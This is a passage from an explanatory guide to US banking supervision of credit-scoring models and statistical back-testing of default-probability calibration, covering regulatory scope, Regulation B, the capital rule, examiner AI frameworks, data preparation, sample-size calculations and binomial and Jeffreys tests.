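| $80 billion bank, logistic regression scorecard | Yes | Large bank, traditional statistical model |
| $80 billion bank, machine-learning PD model | Yes | AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
| $80 billion bank, PD from a large language model | No | Generative AI |
| $8 billion bank, local loans, one purchased score | Probably not | Small, with little exposure to model risk |
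| $8 billion bank, national online loans, many machine-learning scores | Probably | Numerous, complex models |
| Credit union | No | A different federal supervisor |
| Independent online lender | No | Not a banking organization, though a partner bank may ask for evidence |

### What an examiner can still do

Even banks covered by the guidance are free to depart from it. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they may still take supervisory action if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. In its own summary, the FDIC added a qualifier, writing that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism.

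The rules cited in the footnote, which the agencies adopted in 2021, already barred examiners from criticizing a bank for failing to comply with guidance, though examiners could cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. In 2026 the agencies made the limit more prominent by stating it in the introduction to the model risk guidance.

An examiner cannot criticize a bank solely for failing to back-test its probabilities of default (PDs). The examiner has to begin with harm or a breach of law. Suppose a $60 billion bank sets interest rates on $8 billion of card loans using PDs it has never back-tested. If defaults have run at twice the forecast for three years and the losses are reducing the bank's capital, its lending may be an unsafe or unsound practice, and the missing back-test helps explain how that happened. If the same PDs have made the bank's reported loan-loss allowance materially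 wrong, the bank may also have broken the law on regulatory reports.

Regulators have also moved to narrow the grounds for "matters requiring attention", the formal findings examiners use to direct a bank to correct a problem. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting these findings to actual violations of a banking law and to practices that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition or a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve separately instructed its examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks.

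A standard of this kind matters more to calibration than the guidance's disclaimer does. PDs that are half the true default rate on a $20 million pilot would not meet the standard, however careless the validation. The same error could meet it on a portfolio large enough to threaten the bank's capital. A wide range of real but survivable miscalibration falls between these two cases, and there an examiner could offer suggestions that the bank might decline. A bank therefore needs to know its own regulator's current standard, because the model risk guidance does not contain it.

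### Regulation B: revalidation as a condition for using age

Regulation B carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to creditors generally, including credit unions and nonbank lenders. It gives special treatment to a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A system qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
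- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses on bad debts.
- Its developer built and validated it by accepted statistical principles.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary "to maintain predictive ability".

A lender may buy such a system or build one from other lenders' data. If the lender cannot validate the system on its own borrowers during development, it must do so once it has enough experience with them. A system that fails this test no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well for others. The rule thus covers a bank that adopts a bureau's odds chart and later finds a different bad rate at each score.

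Regulation B does not specify how often lenders must revalidate a scoring system. The official commentary requires revalidation often enough for the system to keep meeting recognized professional standards of statistical soundness. The commentary's examples of how to review performance are calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval and checking whether recent applicants still resemble the population used to validate the system. Only the delinquency rates, which are a back-end report in the 1997 bulletin's terminology, are direct evidence of calibration.

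It is also doubtful that "predictive ability" means calibration. A lender that uses the score only to rank applicants could reasonably claim that a scorecard on line B of the OCC's chart still predicts risk. The commentary does not mention predicted default rates, and a lender can tabulate delinquency by score without comparing the results with a forecast.

A system that fails the four conditions is treated as "judgmental", which means the lender may consider an applicant's age only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. A qualifying system may use age directly as a predictive variable, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or older. Revalidation is therefore closer to a condition for using age than to a general duty. A lender whose scorecard ignores age risks little under this provision by neglecting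 revalidation, but if the scorecard includes age, the lender is breaking the law once the system no longer qualifies, unless its use of age also meets the judgmental standard.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed changes to the regulation's standards for proving discrimination and its rules on special lending programs. The proposal did not address the definition of a sound scoring system.

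### The capital rule: an express back-testing duty

The strictest requirement applies to banks that calculate their capital using the internal ratings-based approach. The Federal Reserve's version is 12 CFR 217.122, and the OCC and the FDIC have parallel sections. The rule covers US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important, as well as other organizations with at least $700 billion in assets, or with at least $100 billion in assets and $75 billion in cross-border activity.

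Such a bank must produce "accurate, timely, and reliable" estimates of PD and the other risk parameters. It needs at least five years of default data for its PDs, and it must review the estimates at least annually. It must also validate its systems on an ongoing basis. The validators have to be independent of the people who develop and run the systems, or else the bank has to subject the validation to an independent review. The validation must include three things:

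1. an evaluation of conceptual soundness,
2. ongoing monitoring, including comparison with other models or data (benchmarking),
3. outcomes analysis that includes back-testing.

The three parts closely match the core elements of validation in the 2011 guidance. The agencies have rescinded that guidance, but these banks must still back-test because the requirement is in a regulation. A bank that calculates capital from its PDs and never back-tests them is violating that regulation, so an examiner does not need to prove a loss before citing the bank.

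Even at a very large bank, the duty covers only the systems behind the capital calculation. A scorecard used only to approve applications is not covered unless its output feeds those systems. The probability of default (PD) in the rule is a best estimate of the long-run average one-year default rate over a mix of economic conditions. If the long-run PD for a group of card accounts is 2% and 3% default in a recession year, the estimate may still be correct. If the 2% had been a forecast for pricing that year's loans, the actual default rate would have been 50% higher than predicted. The rule sets no numerical limit on the gap between the PD and the actual default rate in either case.

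Reform could remove the back-testing duty in section 217.122. In July 2023 the agencies proposed to stop banks from using their own models to calculate capital for credit risk. They did not finalize that proposal, but work on a replacement has continued. If a final rule abolishes the internal ratings approach, the duty will probably go too, so anyone relying on the section may want to check that it is still in force. Banks would still need accurate PDs to set prices and reserves, but no capital regulation would require them to test those PDs.

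### New guides for examiners on AI

The generative and agentic systems excluded in April are the subject of a separate document, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54. It introduces a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not a machine that surpasses people. The term covers everything that federal law already called AI, so it includes machine-learning scorecards.

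The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other business. The OCC noted that the principles of the April guidance apply to non-generative, non-agentic models, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models. Under the framework, examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank may classify its uses of AI by their consequences and by how much authority it gives the AI, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

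Model risk management is one of the framework's sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes this component as suggesting that some of the usual principles may be instructive, with the scope and frequency of the work adapted to features such as non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs). Non-determinism makes calibration harder to test. If a language model gives an applicant a PD of 2% on one run and 3% on the next, a bank that wants to back-test the model needs to store the PD it actually used.

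The framework creates no new obligations. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Many will probably do so anyway. Banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks the force of a rule (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Reuters, 2026).

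State supervisors had moved first. On September 16, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced a guide to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks, state-licensed nonbank lenders and other financial firms (CSBS, 2026). The guide therefore covers some lenders that the federal guidance does not. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and the guide gives them questions, document lists and risk tiers that they may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was describing AI oversight as part of routine state supervision.

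In April the OCC announced that the federal agencies planned to issue a request for information, a formal invitation for public comment, "in the near future." It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether the agencies had published it by early December 2026.

### The dispute over non-binding guidance

Supporters of the lighter approach point to differences among banks. The agencies wrote that a practice that works at one organization may not work at another, and that models are essential to staying competitive. The title page of Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes greater flexibility as the purpose of the revision. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly wants a lighter regulatory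 touch for low-risk uses of AI and is working with foreign regulators to emphasize innovation (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

For calibration, this case is strongest at small lenders. A bank with 400 loans and a PD of 2% expects eight defaults a year, but even if the PD is right, chance could easily produce five or twelve. The bank would spend money on an annual back-test and learn little from it, so requiring one would mostly produce paperwork. The case is much weaker for a card issuer with millions of accounts, which can compare predicted and actual defaults cheaply and precisely.

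American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies have left banks to work out the difficult questions about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, although that figure counts legal disputes and doesn't measure the accuracy of credit scores. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to do the opposite.

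Others think the absence of rules matters less than either side believes. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that generative AI may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but insists that banks must still address its risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, points out that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

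Most of this argument concerns new kinds of AI. For an ordinary scorecard, the practical difficulty is timing. If validators have to justify a back-test by what a wrong probability of default (PD) would cost the bank, they will find it easy to do so after a bad year but hard in a good one, when the bank could still correct its prices before the losses arrive.

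## Preparing the data for a back-test

The result of a back-test depends on choices the validator makes before running any statistical test. Suppose a lender scores 10,000 accounts with an average PD of 1.5%. Over the next 12 months, 150 of them go bad and another 2,000 close early with nothing owing. The bad rate is 1.5%, exactly as forecast, if the validator keeps the closed accounts in the sample, but if the validator drops them, it rises to 1.9% and the model seems to have underpredicted, with the bad rate about a quarter above the forecast. The validator should therefore record these choices in writing before looking at the outcomes, and should normally make the same ones the model's developers made.

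### Which accounts count as bad

The definition of a bad account in the test has to match the one used to estimate the PD. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a booklet for examiners, describes a bad account as seriously delinquent or worse, such as bankrupt, charged off or repossessed, but does not specify how many days past due count as serious. In the booklet's worked example, about 67% of balances that are 60 days past due reach 90 days. At that rate, a 60-day definition would capture about 50% more in balances than a 90-day one, so a perfectly calibrated 90-day PD would look far too low when tested against it.

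A bank that can still choose its definition of a bad account can make the test more sensitive with a looser one, which counts more accounts as bad and does so sooner. But a stricter definition is closer to the losses the bank wants to price.

Charge-off is a tempting definition because every bank records it, but the FDIC cautioned that lenders do not necessarily define "bad" the same way for scoring and for charge-off. Under the policy in the OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a bank writes off an unsecured installment loan in the month it reaches 120 days past due, a fraudulent loan within 90 days of discovering the fraud, and a deceased borrower's loan once it determines the loss. A validator who counts every charge-off will include frauds and deaths, which the developers may have left out. (Neither OCC booklet is among the documents that the OCC rescinded in April 2026, or on the list in its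 June bulletin *Credit Risk* (2026).)

The count of days past due depends on the bank's rules. The OCC policy lets a bank treat a payment of at least 90% of the amount due as a full payment, or add partial payments together, but not both on the same loan. A borrower who pays 92% of every installment stays current under the first method and falls a full payment behind after about a year under the second. If the bank switched methods after the developers built the model, the bad rate could change even if borrowers paid exactly as before.

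The validator should usually count accounts that were bad at any time in the outcome window, not only those that are bad on its last day. A last-day count misses borrowers who reached 90 days past due and then caught up. It also misses accounts that the bank re-aged, meaning it reset them to current although the borrower had not made all the missed payments.

### The outcome window and the out-of-time sample

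The outcome window should be as long as the forecast horizon. FICO scores rank consumers by the chance of serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring, according to the FDIC. Behavior scores, which lenders compute from existing customers' payment records, cover only the next six to 12 months, according to the OCC. Halving a 24-month PD does not give a 12-month PD, partly because new accounts take time to go bad. If default means 90 days past due and the window is 12 months, a borrower who pays for ten months and then stops counts as good. A longer window catches such borrowers, but by the time it closes, the results reflect a lending policy that may be two years old.

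The sample also has to be out of time. At the OCC's 2006 workshop, a speaker defined an out-of-time sample as one whose observation and performance periods both differ from those of the development sample. The performance period is easy to forget. Suppose the developers took accounts scored in January 2023 and followed them to the end of 2024. Accounts scored in June 2024 are new to the model, but half a year of their outcomes falls within the period the developers followed. Accounts scored from January 2025 have no such overlap.

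For each account, the validator needs the score and probability of default (PD) that the bank stored when it made the prediction. Rescoring old accounts from today's credit files would let later delinquencies leak into the prediction and make the model look better than it was.

### Closed, sold and modified accounts

An account that closes with nothing owing can no longer default, so under the usual definition of probability of default (PD) it counts as good and belongs in the sample. Dropping closed accounts is right only if the developers also dropped them when building the model.

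Sold accounts are harder to classify because the bank stops seeing their outcomes. An account that met the definition of bad before the sale counts as bad. If an account was 60 days past due when the bank sold it, the validator needs the buyer's records or an explicit assumption about the outcome. The validator can reasonably leave out sold accounts that were current if the choice of which to sell depended only on information the score already reflects. If buyers picked the better loans on other grounds, the remaining accounts will default more often than their PDs imply, even if the model is sound.

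A loan modification can hide a default. If a borrower misses two payments and the bank moves them to the end of the loan, the account becomes current again. The bank should have the data to spot this, since under the OCC booklet, examiners check whether reports separately identify loans the bank has re-aged, extended, deferred, renewed or rewritten, and how many times. The booklet exempts routine offers such as a holiday skip-a-payment, which are weak evidence of distress.

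The guidance does not specify how to count modified accounts. One workable approach is to run the test twice, first counting them as good and then as bad. If 150 of 10,000 accounts are bad by days past due and the bank has given hardship terms to 60 others, the bad rate is 1.5% in the first test and 2.1% in the second. A validator who reports only the first figure should be able to show that the 60 have mostly kept paying.

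### From a bureau score to a PD

A bureau score ranks a lender's customers and may come with an industry odds chart, but it doesn't give a probability of default (PD) for those customers. The FDIC told examiners to expect a bank to develop its own odds chart once it has enough history. The simplest is a table of bad rates by score band. It assumes little about the shape of the relationship between score and bad rate, but the rates are unstable in bands with few accounts, and a higher score band can show a higher bad rate than a lower one by chance.

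Logistic regression of outcome on score gives a smoother mapping. The bank takes accounts it scored at some past date, marks each as good or bad at the end of the window, and fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × score

where p is the PD. Suppose the fit gives a = 8.606 and b = 0.01733. At a score of 680 the right-hand side is −3.178, the odds are 24 to 1, and the PD is 4.0%. Since ln 2 / 0.01733 is 40, every 40 points doubles the odds, so the PD is 7.7% at 640 and 2.0% at 720. The formula forces the log odds onto a straight line. If the observed log odds bend, as they did for Sinay and colleagues, the bank can add a curved term.

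The bank must back-test the mapping on a later group of accounts, not on the accounts it used to fit the mapping. A standard logistic regression with an intercept makes the average PD exactly equal to the bad rate of the fitting sample, so the overall comparison cannot fail on those accounts.

### Choosing the score bands

Grouping accounts into score bands lets the validator see whether errors at different scores cancel out. The forecast for each band should be the average of its accounts' PDs, not the PD at its midpoint. For example, a band might have equal numbers of accounts at 180, 200 and 220, on a scale where 200 means odds of 60 to 1 against default and every 20 points doubles those odds. The three PDs are 3.23%, 1.64% and 0.83%, which average 1.90%. A validator who used the midpoint would expect 1.64%, so defaults would appear 16% higher than forecast even if the model were perfectly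 calibrated.

Narrow bands follow the risk more closely but contain fewer bad accounts. In an example from the OCC's workshop, one group has 500 borrowers and a true default rate of 4%, and another has 250 borrowers and a rate of 6%. Estimating the two rates separately gives a total mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of 0.000302. Merging the groups reduces the variance but biases both estimates, which raises the total to 0.000341, so separate bands are slightly better. With half as many borrowers in each group, merging is better, with a total error of about 0.00046 compared with about 0.00060 for separate estimates.

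As with performance thresholds, the validator should fix the bands before seeing the outcomes.

### Applicants the bank refused

Refused applicants have no repayment record, so a back-test can support the PDs above the cutoff but provides very little evidence for those below it. If a bank has never lent to applicants scoring below 200 and wants to lower its cutoff to 180, its PDs for the new customers are extrapolations, however well the model has performed so far.

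How far to trust an extrapolation depends on why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard distinction. Outcomes are "missing at random" if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics X, approval (a) is unrelated to repayment (y), so that P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). This holds if the bank always follows the score. Logistic regression then needs no correction in principle, though the bank still has to assume that the fitted relationship also holds below the cutoff.

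Outcomes are "missing not at random" if approval also depended on something outside the recorded data. Overrides are the obvious example. Suppose loan officers approve 100 of 1,000 applicants who score 180, choosing those with large savings that aren't in the model's data. If 1% of those approved default, against a predicted PD of 3.2%, the prediction may still be accurate for the other 900.

Reject inference, the modeler's attempt to fill this gap, takes several forms that rest on different assumptions:

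| Method | What the modeler does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | Labels each reject good or bad by its score on a model of approved accounts | That model also works for rejects |
| Parceling | Sorts rejects into score ranges and labels a share of each as bad, often a higher share than among approved accounts | The modeler's guess about the extra risk is right |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved accounts that resemble the whole applicant population | Outcomes are missing at random, and such accounts exist |
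| Joint selection model | Estimates approval and repayment together | The unexplained parts of both follow a normal distribution |

There is little evidence on whether reject inference helps, because a proper test requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), by Kozodoi and colleagues, called for a comparison on an unbiased sample with actual outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants. In 2024, the same group had something close to that, a set of consumer microloans that a lender had approved at random. They concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard. They also found that testing these methods on previously approved clients, as most earlier studies had done, gives misleading results.

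They had more success with evaluation. Their method starts from a prior belief about how likely each reject is to be bad, simulates outcomes from it, and measures the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. Using it to choose acceptance rates raised profit by about 8% in their experiments. That is encouraging for a bank setting its cutoff, but the result still depends on the prior.

None of these inferred outcomes belongs in a calibration back-test. If a model supplies the missing outcomes, comparing its PDs with them partly compares the model with itself. A lender can instead observe real outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff. The FDIC considered this prohibitively expensive, which is surely right for mortgages but less obvious for small loans. Five hundred loans of $1,000, with a 10% bad rate and a 60% loss on each bad account, would lose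 about $30,000 before interest income.

### How many accounts the test needs

A test can miss a bad model because the sample is small. A test's power is its chance of detecting an error of a given size. For example, a bank might want an 80% chance of detecting that the true default rate is 20% above the forecast, using a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the forecast is right.

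Let E be the number of bad accounts the model predicts. If the forecast is right, defaults are independent and the PD is small, the actual count has a standard deviation of about √E. The test raises an alarm above E + 1.645√E. If the true rate is 20% higher, the count centers on 1.2E with a standard deviation of √(1.2E). For an 80% chance of an alarm, the alarm level has to lie 0.842 of these standard deviations below 1.2E:

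E + 1.645√E = 1.2E − 0.842√(1.2E)

Subtracting E and dividing by √E gives

0.2√E = 1.645 + 0.842 × √1.2 = 2.567

so √E is 12.83 and E is about 165. At a PD of 1.5% that means 165 / 0.015, or about 11,000 accounts. For any proportional excess d, the same steps give E = ((1.645 + 0.842√(1 + d)) / d)².

| True rate above forecast by | Expected bad accounts | Accounts at 0.5% PD | Accounts at 1.5% PD | Accounts at 5% PD |
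|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 639 | 128,000 | 43,000 | 12,800 |
| 20% | 165 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| 50% | 29 | 5,700 | 1,900 | 570 |

(At a PD of 5% an exact calculation needs about 5% fewer accounts.)

These numbers apply to each comparison separately. If the 11,000 accounts are split into ten bands, each band has on average 16 or 17 expected bad accounts, and the test can reliably detect only an excess of about two-thirds or more. A small bank with 400 loans and eight expected defaults is unlikely to detect an excess unless defaults are nearly double the expected number.

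In practice, a back-test needs even more accounts. The speaker who presented such tests at the OCC's workshop warned that defaults "almost certainly" are not independent. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so 11,000 accounts from one bad year contain less information than the formula assumes.

### Portfolios with few defaults

A small book of prime loans may never produce 165 bad accounts in a year. Pooling is the easiest remedy. The bank can merge neighboring score bands, combine similar products or join a data pool with other lenders. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the pooled data.

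Adding years of data also helps, and brings in a wider range of economic conditions. But the validator should avoid counting the same default repeatedly. If a bank starts a new 12-month test every month, one default can appear in 12 of them, so a year of these tests gives far fewer than 12 independent results.

When there are almost no defaults, an upper confidence bound at least shows which PDs the data rule out. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, work through a portfolio of 800 borrowers, with 100 in the best grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C. With independent defaults, the chance of seeing none among n borrowers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest PD consistent with that at confidence level γ is

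p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

For grade C, n is 300, the number of borrowers in that grade. The method assumes that the ranking is right, so grade A's PD can't exceed grade C's. The most cautious assumption for grade A is therefore that all three grades share one PD, which makes n all 800 borrowers. For grade B, n is the 700 borrowers in B and C.

| Grade | No defaults, 50% confidence | No defaults, 95% confidence | Two defaults in B and one in C, 95% confidence |
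|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.97% |
| B | 0.10% | 0.43% | 1.10% |
| C | 0.23% | 0.99% | 1.57% |

The bounds depend heavily on the confidence level, and the data don't determine which level to use. Pluto and Tasche thought levels below 95% were more appropriate for estimating a PD. The bounds also depend on correlation. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for it, using the lowest value in Basel II's formula for corporate loans, the 95% bound for grade C with no defaults rose from 0.99% to 2.78%.

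Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, uses a Bayesian estimate, so the bank doesn't have to choose a confidence level. The estimate starts from a prior distribution, which the bank has to justify, and updates it with the data. Tasche's prior treats every PD from zero to one as equally likely. With this prior and independent defaults, if none of 800 borrowers defaults, the mean of the updated distribution is 1/802, or 0.12%.

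In a back-test, these methods can suggest that a PD is too high, but a year without defaults can't show that it is too low. If a bank gives grade C a PD of 1.5% and sees no defaults among 300 borrowers, the 95% bound of 0.99% suggests that the PD is too high, provided defaults are independent. If the bank's PD is 0.1%, the same record is consistent with it, but it would also be consistent with a PD of 0.5%.

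### Early warning while outcomes mature

Testing a 12-month PD on a full year of new accounts takes two years from the first approval to the last outcome. One speaker at the OCC's workshop wrote in a slide on reducing model risk, "Cannot wait for backtesting results". Banks therefore watch measures that change sooner, including population stability reports on the mix of applicants.

Vintage curves come closest to an early calibration test. They track each vintage's cumulative bad rate month by month, so a bank can compare it with the development sample at the same age, as the OCC suggested in its now-rescinded 2021 booklet. The workshop slides also split the comparison by score, plotting bad rates in ten score groups for several vintages at 15 months. Suppose that in past vintages a quarter of the accounts that went bad within the window had done so by month six. If 0.6% of a new vintage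 is bad at month six, the projected final rate is 2.4%, and a bank that forecast 1.5% has reason to investigate. But the projection assumes that a quarter of the new vintage's bad accounts also go bad by month six. If borrowers are getting into trouble earlier than before, the final rate may be well below 2.4%.

Roll rates give a faster reading of existing accounts. They measure the share of balances that moves from one stage of delinquency to the next. In the OCC's card example, 3.42% of current balances roll to 30 days past due, 42.58% of those to 60 days, 67.12% of those to 90 and 72.12% of those to 120. Balances 120 days past due count as a total loss, so multiplying the four rates gives a loss rate of 0.70% on current balances. Adding expected losses on balances already past due brings the loss forecast for the whole portfolio over the next four months to 2.93%, or $30.6 million.

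The OCC considers roll rates quite accurate for up to nine months. After that they lose predictive power, because they are slow to reflect changes in the quality of accounts that are still current, such as those caused by a lower cutoff. They also miss borrowers who go straight into bankruptcy. And they are based on dollars, whereas a PD is based on the number of accounts, so a few large balances can change a roll rate without affecting calibration.

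A bank can also compare its PDs with those of another model. The FDIC valued this benchmarking because it gives results sooner than a back-test, but noted that a difference does not necessarily mean the bank's model is wrong, since the other model may use different data or methods. Two models built on data from the same prosperous years can also agree closely while both underestimate defaults, and the bank will find this out only once the loan outcomes are known.

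## Statistical tests of calibration, worked on one portfolio

Once the outcome window has closed, the validator has a PD and an outcome for every account and can test whether the two differ by more than chance would produce. There are many tests for this, and they can disagree about the same accounts. The invented portfolio below clearly fails one standard test and passes another. For simplicity, every account in a score band has the same PD.

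| Band | Accounts | PD | Expected bads | Observed bads | Observed bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 24 | 0.60% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 41 | 1.37% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 52 | 2.60% |
| 4 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 47 | 5.88% |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 21 | 10.50% |
| All | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 | 185 | 1.85% |

The bank expected 150 bad accounts and got 185, 23% more. A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the PDs are right (or at least not too low). It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true. The examples below use the common 5% threshold, so the PDs fail if the p-value is under 0.05.

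All of these tests assume independent defaults. Real defaults cluster, so false alarms are more common than the p-values imply.

### The whole portfolio

The simplest test compares the total number of bad accounts with the total forecast. If an account has a given PD, its outcome (1 for bad, 0 for good) has a variance of PD × (1 − PD). Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the test statistic is

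z = (observed − expected) / √(sum over accounts of PD × (1 − PD))

The five bands contribute 19.9, 29.7, 39.2, 38.0 and 18.0 to the variance. The total is 144.8 and its square root is 12.03, so z = 35 / 12.03 = 2.91. Under a normal approximation, the chance of a z this high is about 0.002 (an exact calculation gives about 0.003). The model clearly fails the test, since the threshold for failure was 170 bad accounts and there were 185.

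Some validators simplify the calculation by assigning all 10,000 accounts the average PD of 1.5%. The standard deviation is then 12.16 and z is 2.88. The difference from using individual PDs is negligible here, but it grows when some accounts have very high PDs.

The test covers only the total, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, gives a made-up example with three rating grades. The average PD and the overall default rate are both 3.29%, but in the riskiest grade 12% of borrowers default against a PD of 8.92%, too many to attribute to chance.

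### The binomial test, band by band

To find such errors, the validator can test each band separately. If N accounts share one PD and default independently, the number of bad accounts follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least D bad accounts, where D is the number observed:

p-value = sum from i = D to N of C(N, i) × PDⁱ × (1 − PD)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i accounts out of N. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank capital standards, published a version of this test in *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of research papers. In that version, the validator finds the smallest number of bad accounts with a p-value at or below the threshold. For the second band that number is 40. The bank had 41, so the band fails.

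With a few dozen expected bads, the normal approximation is usually close enough. Here are both versions, along with the Jeffreys test described below:

| Band | z | p-value, normal approximation | p-value, exact binomial | p-value, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
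| 5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

In a one-sided test for PDs that are too low, the second and third bands fail and the other three pass. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010), which also uses exact binomial tests for each grade, notes that regulators may care only about underestimates, while a bank's own risk manager wants to find errors in either direction. A two-sided test roughly doubles each p-value. Under the normal approximation, the second band still fails, with a p-value of 0.044, but the third passes at 0.055. Under the exact binomial test, both pass.

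A grade with many borrowers can fail a calibration test over a trivial error. Casellina and colleagues compare a PD of 0.83% with a default rate of 0.92%. The grade passes with 500 or 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000, although the difference is 0.09 percentage points in every case. They also found a real grade with 9,493 borrowers, a PD of 1.54% and 166 defaults that narrowly failed. Raising the PD by 0.036 percentage points would have made it pass, yet about €29 billion of loans counted as miscalibrated because the grade failed. A p-value measures how strong the evidence of an error is, so a validation report should always give the size of the error as well.

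In their main exercise, they ran the test on 2,250 yearly observations of rating grades at 45 EU banks, all for loans to small and medium-sized businesses between 2017 and 2024. The test flagged 301 of them, or 13.4%, even though the banks' PDs, weighted by exposure, averaged about one and a half times the default rates. They regard these figures as an upper bound because the test assumes independence.

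### Correcting for several tests

Each band has up to a 5% chance of failing when its PD is right. With five independent bands, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A bank that tests twenty grades should expect one false alarm, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision paper points out.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five bands, a band fails only if its p-value is below 1%, and none is that low. Holm's correction, which is less strict, first compares the smallest p-value with the same 1% and stops if it is higher, so it gives the same result.

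The correction makes the test weaker, so the second band would now need 44 bad accounts to fail instead of 40. A correction of this kind also treats each band separately, so it does not account for all five bands missing in the same direction.

### The Jeffreys test

In 2019 the European Central Bank asked the banks it supervises for standardized annual validation reports and proposed a Bayesian alternative to the binomial test for their PDs. Tasche (2020), in *Proving prediction prudence*, sets out how it works. The validator starts from a prior distribution for the true PD, Beta(½, ½), which is a conventional choice for someone with no prior information. After D bad accounts out of N, the updated (posterior) distribution is

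Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½)

This p-value is the probability, given the prior and the data, that the true PD is no higher than the bank's forecast. That makes it easier to explain to a risk committee than an ordinary p-value. For the second band, the posterior is Beta(41.5, 2959.5), with a mean of 1.38%. The probability that the true PD is no higher than the forecast of 1% is 2.6%, so the band fails.

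The results in the table are close to the binomial ones because the two formulas are nearly the same. The exact binomial p-value also equals the share of a beta distribution below the PD, but with parameters D and N − D + 1 instead of D + ½ and N − D + ½. A difference of half an account has little effect when there are 41 bads. Casellina and colleagues got identical results from the two tests in simulations with portfolios of 500 to 10,000 borrowers.

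The difference matters when defaults are very rare. Suppose a grade has 100 borrowers and a PD of 0.1%, and one of them defaults. The grade passes the binomial test with a p-value of 0.095 but fails the Jeffreys test with a p-value of 0.022. Neither result is obviously right, since one default is very little evidence and the prior strongly influences the Jeffreys p-value.

Tasche's broader objection also applies to the one-sided binomial test. Both tests start by assuming that the PD is high enough, so a pass means only that there was too little evidence to reject that assumption. To show that a PD is prudent, the bank has to test the opposite hypothesis, that the PD is too low, and reject it. The fifth band passes the usual test with 21 bads against 20 expected. To pass the reversed test at 5%, it would need 12 or fewer.

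Tasche also recommended running each test twice, once counting every account equally and once weighting accounts by exposure. If the accounts that go bad have larger balances than the rest, a PD can be right for the number of defaults and still too low for the dollars in default. He suggested treating a failure on either version as a warning, but calling the PDs prudent only if both versions support it.

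### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is a chi-square test that checks all the bands at once, so there is no need to correct for multiple tests. It takes each band's miss, squares it, divides by the variance and adds up the results:

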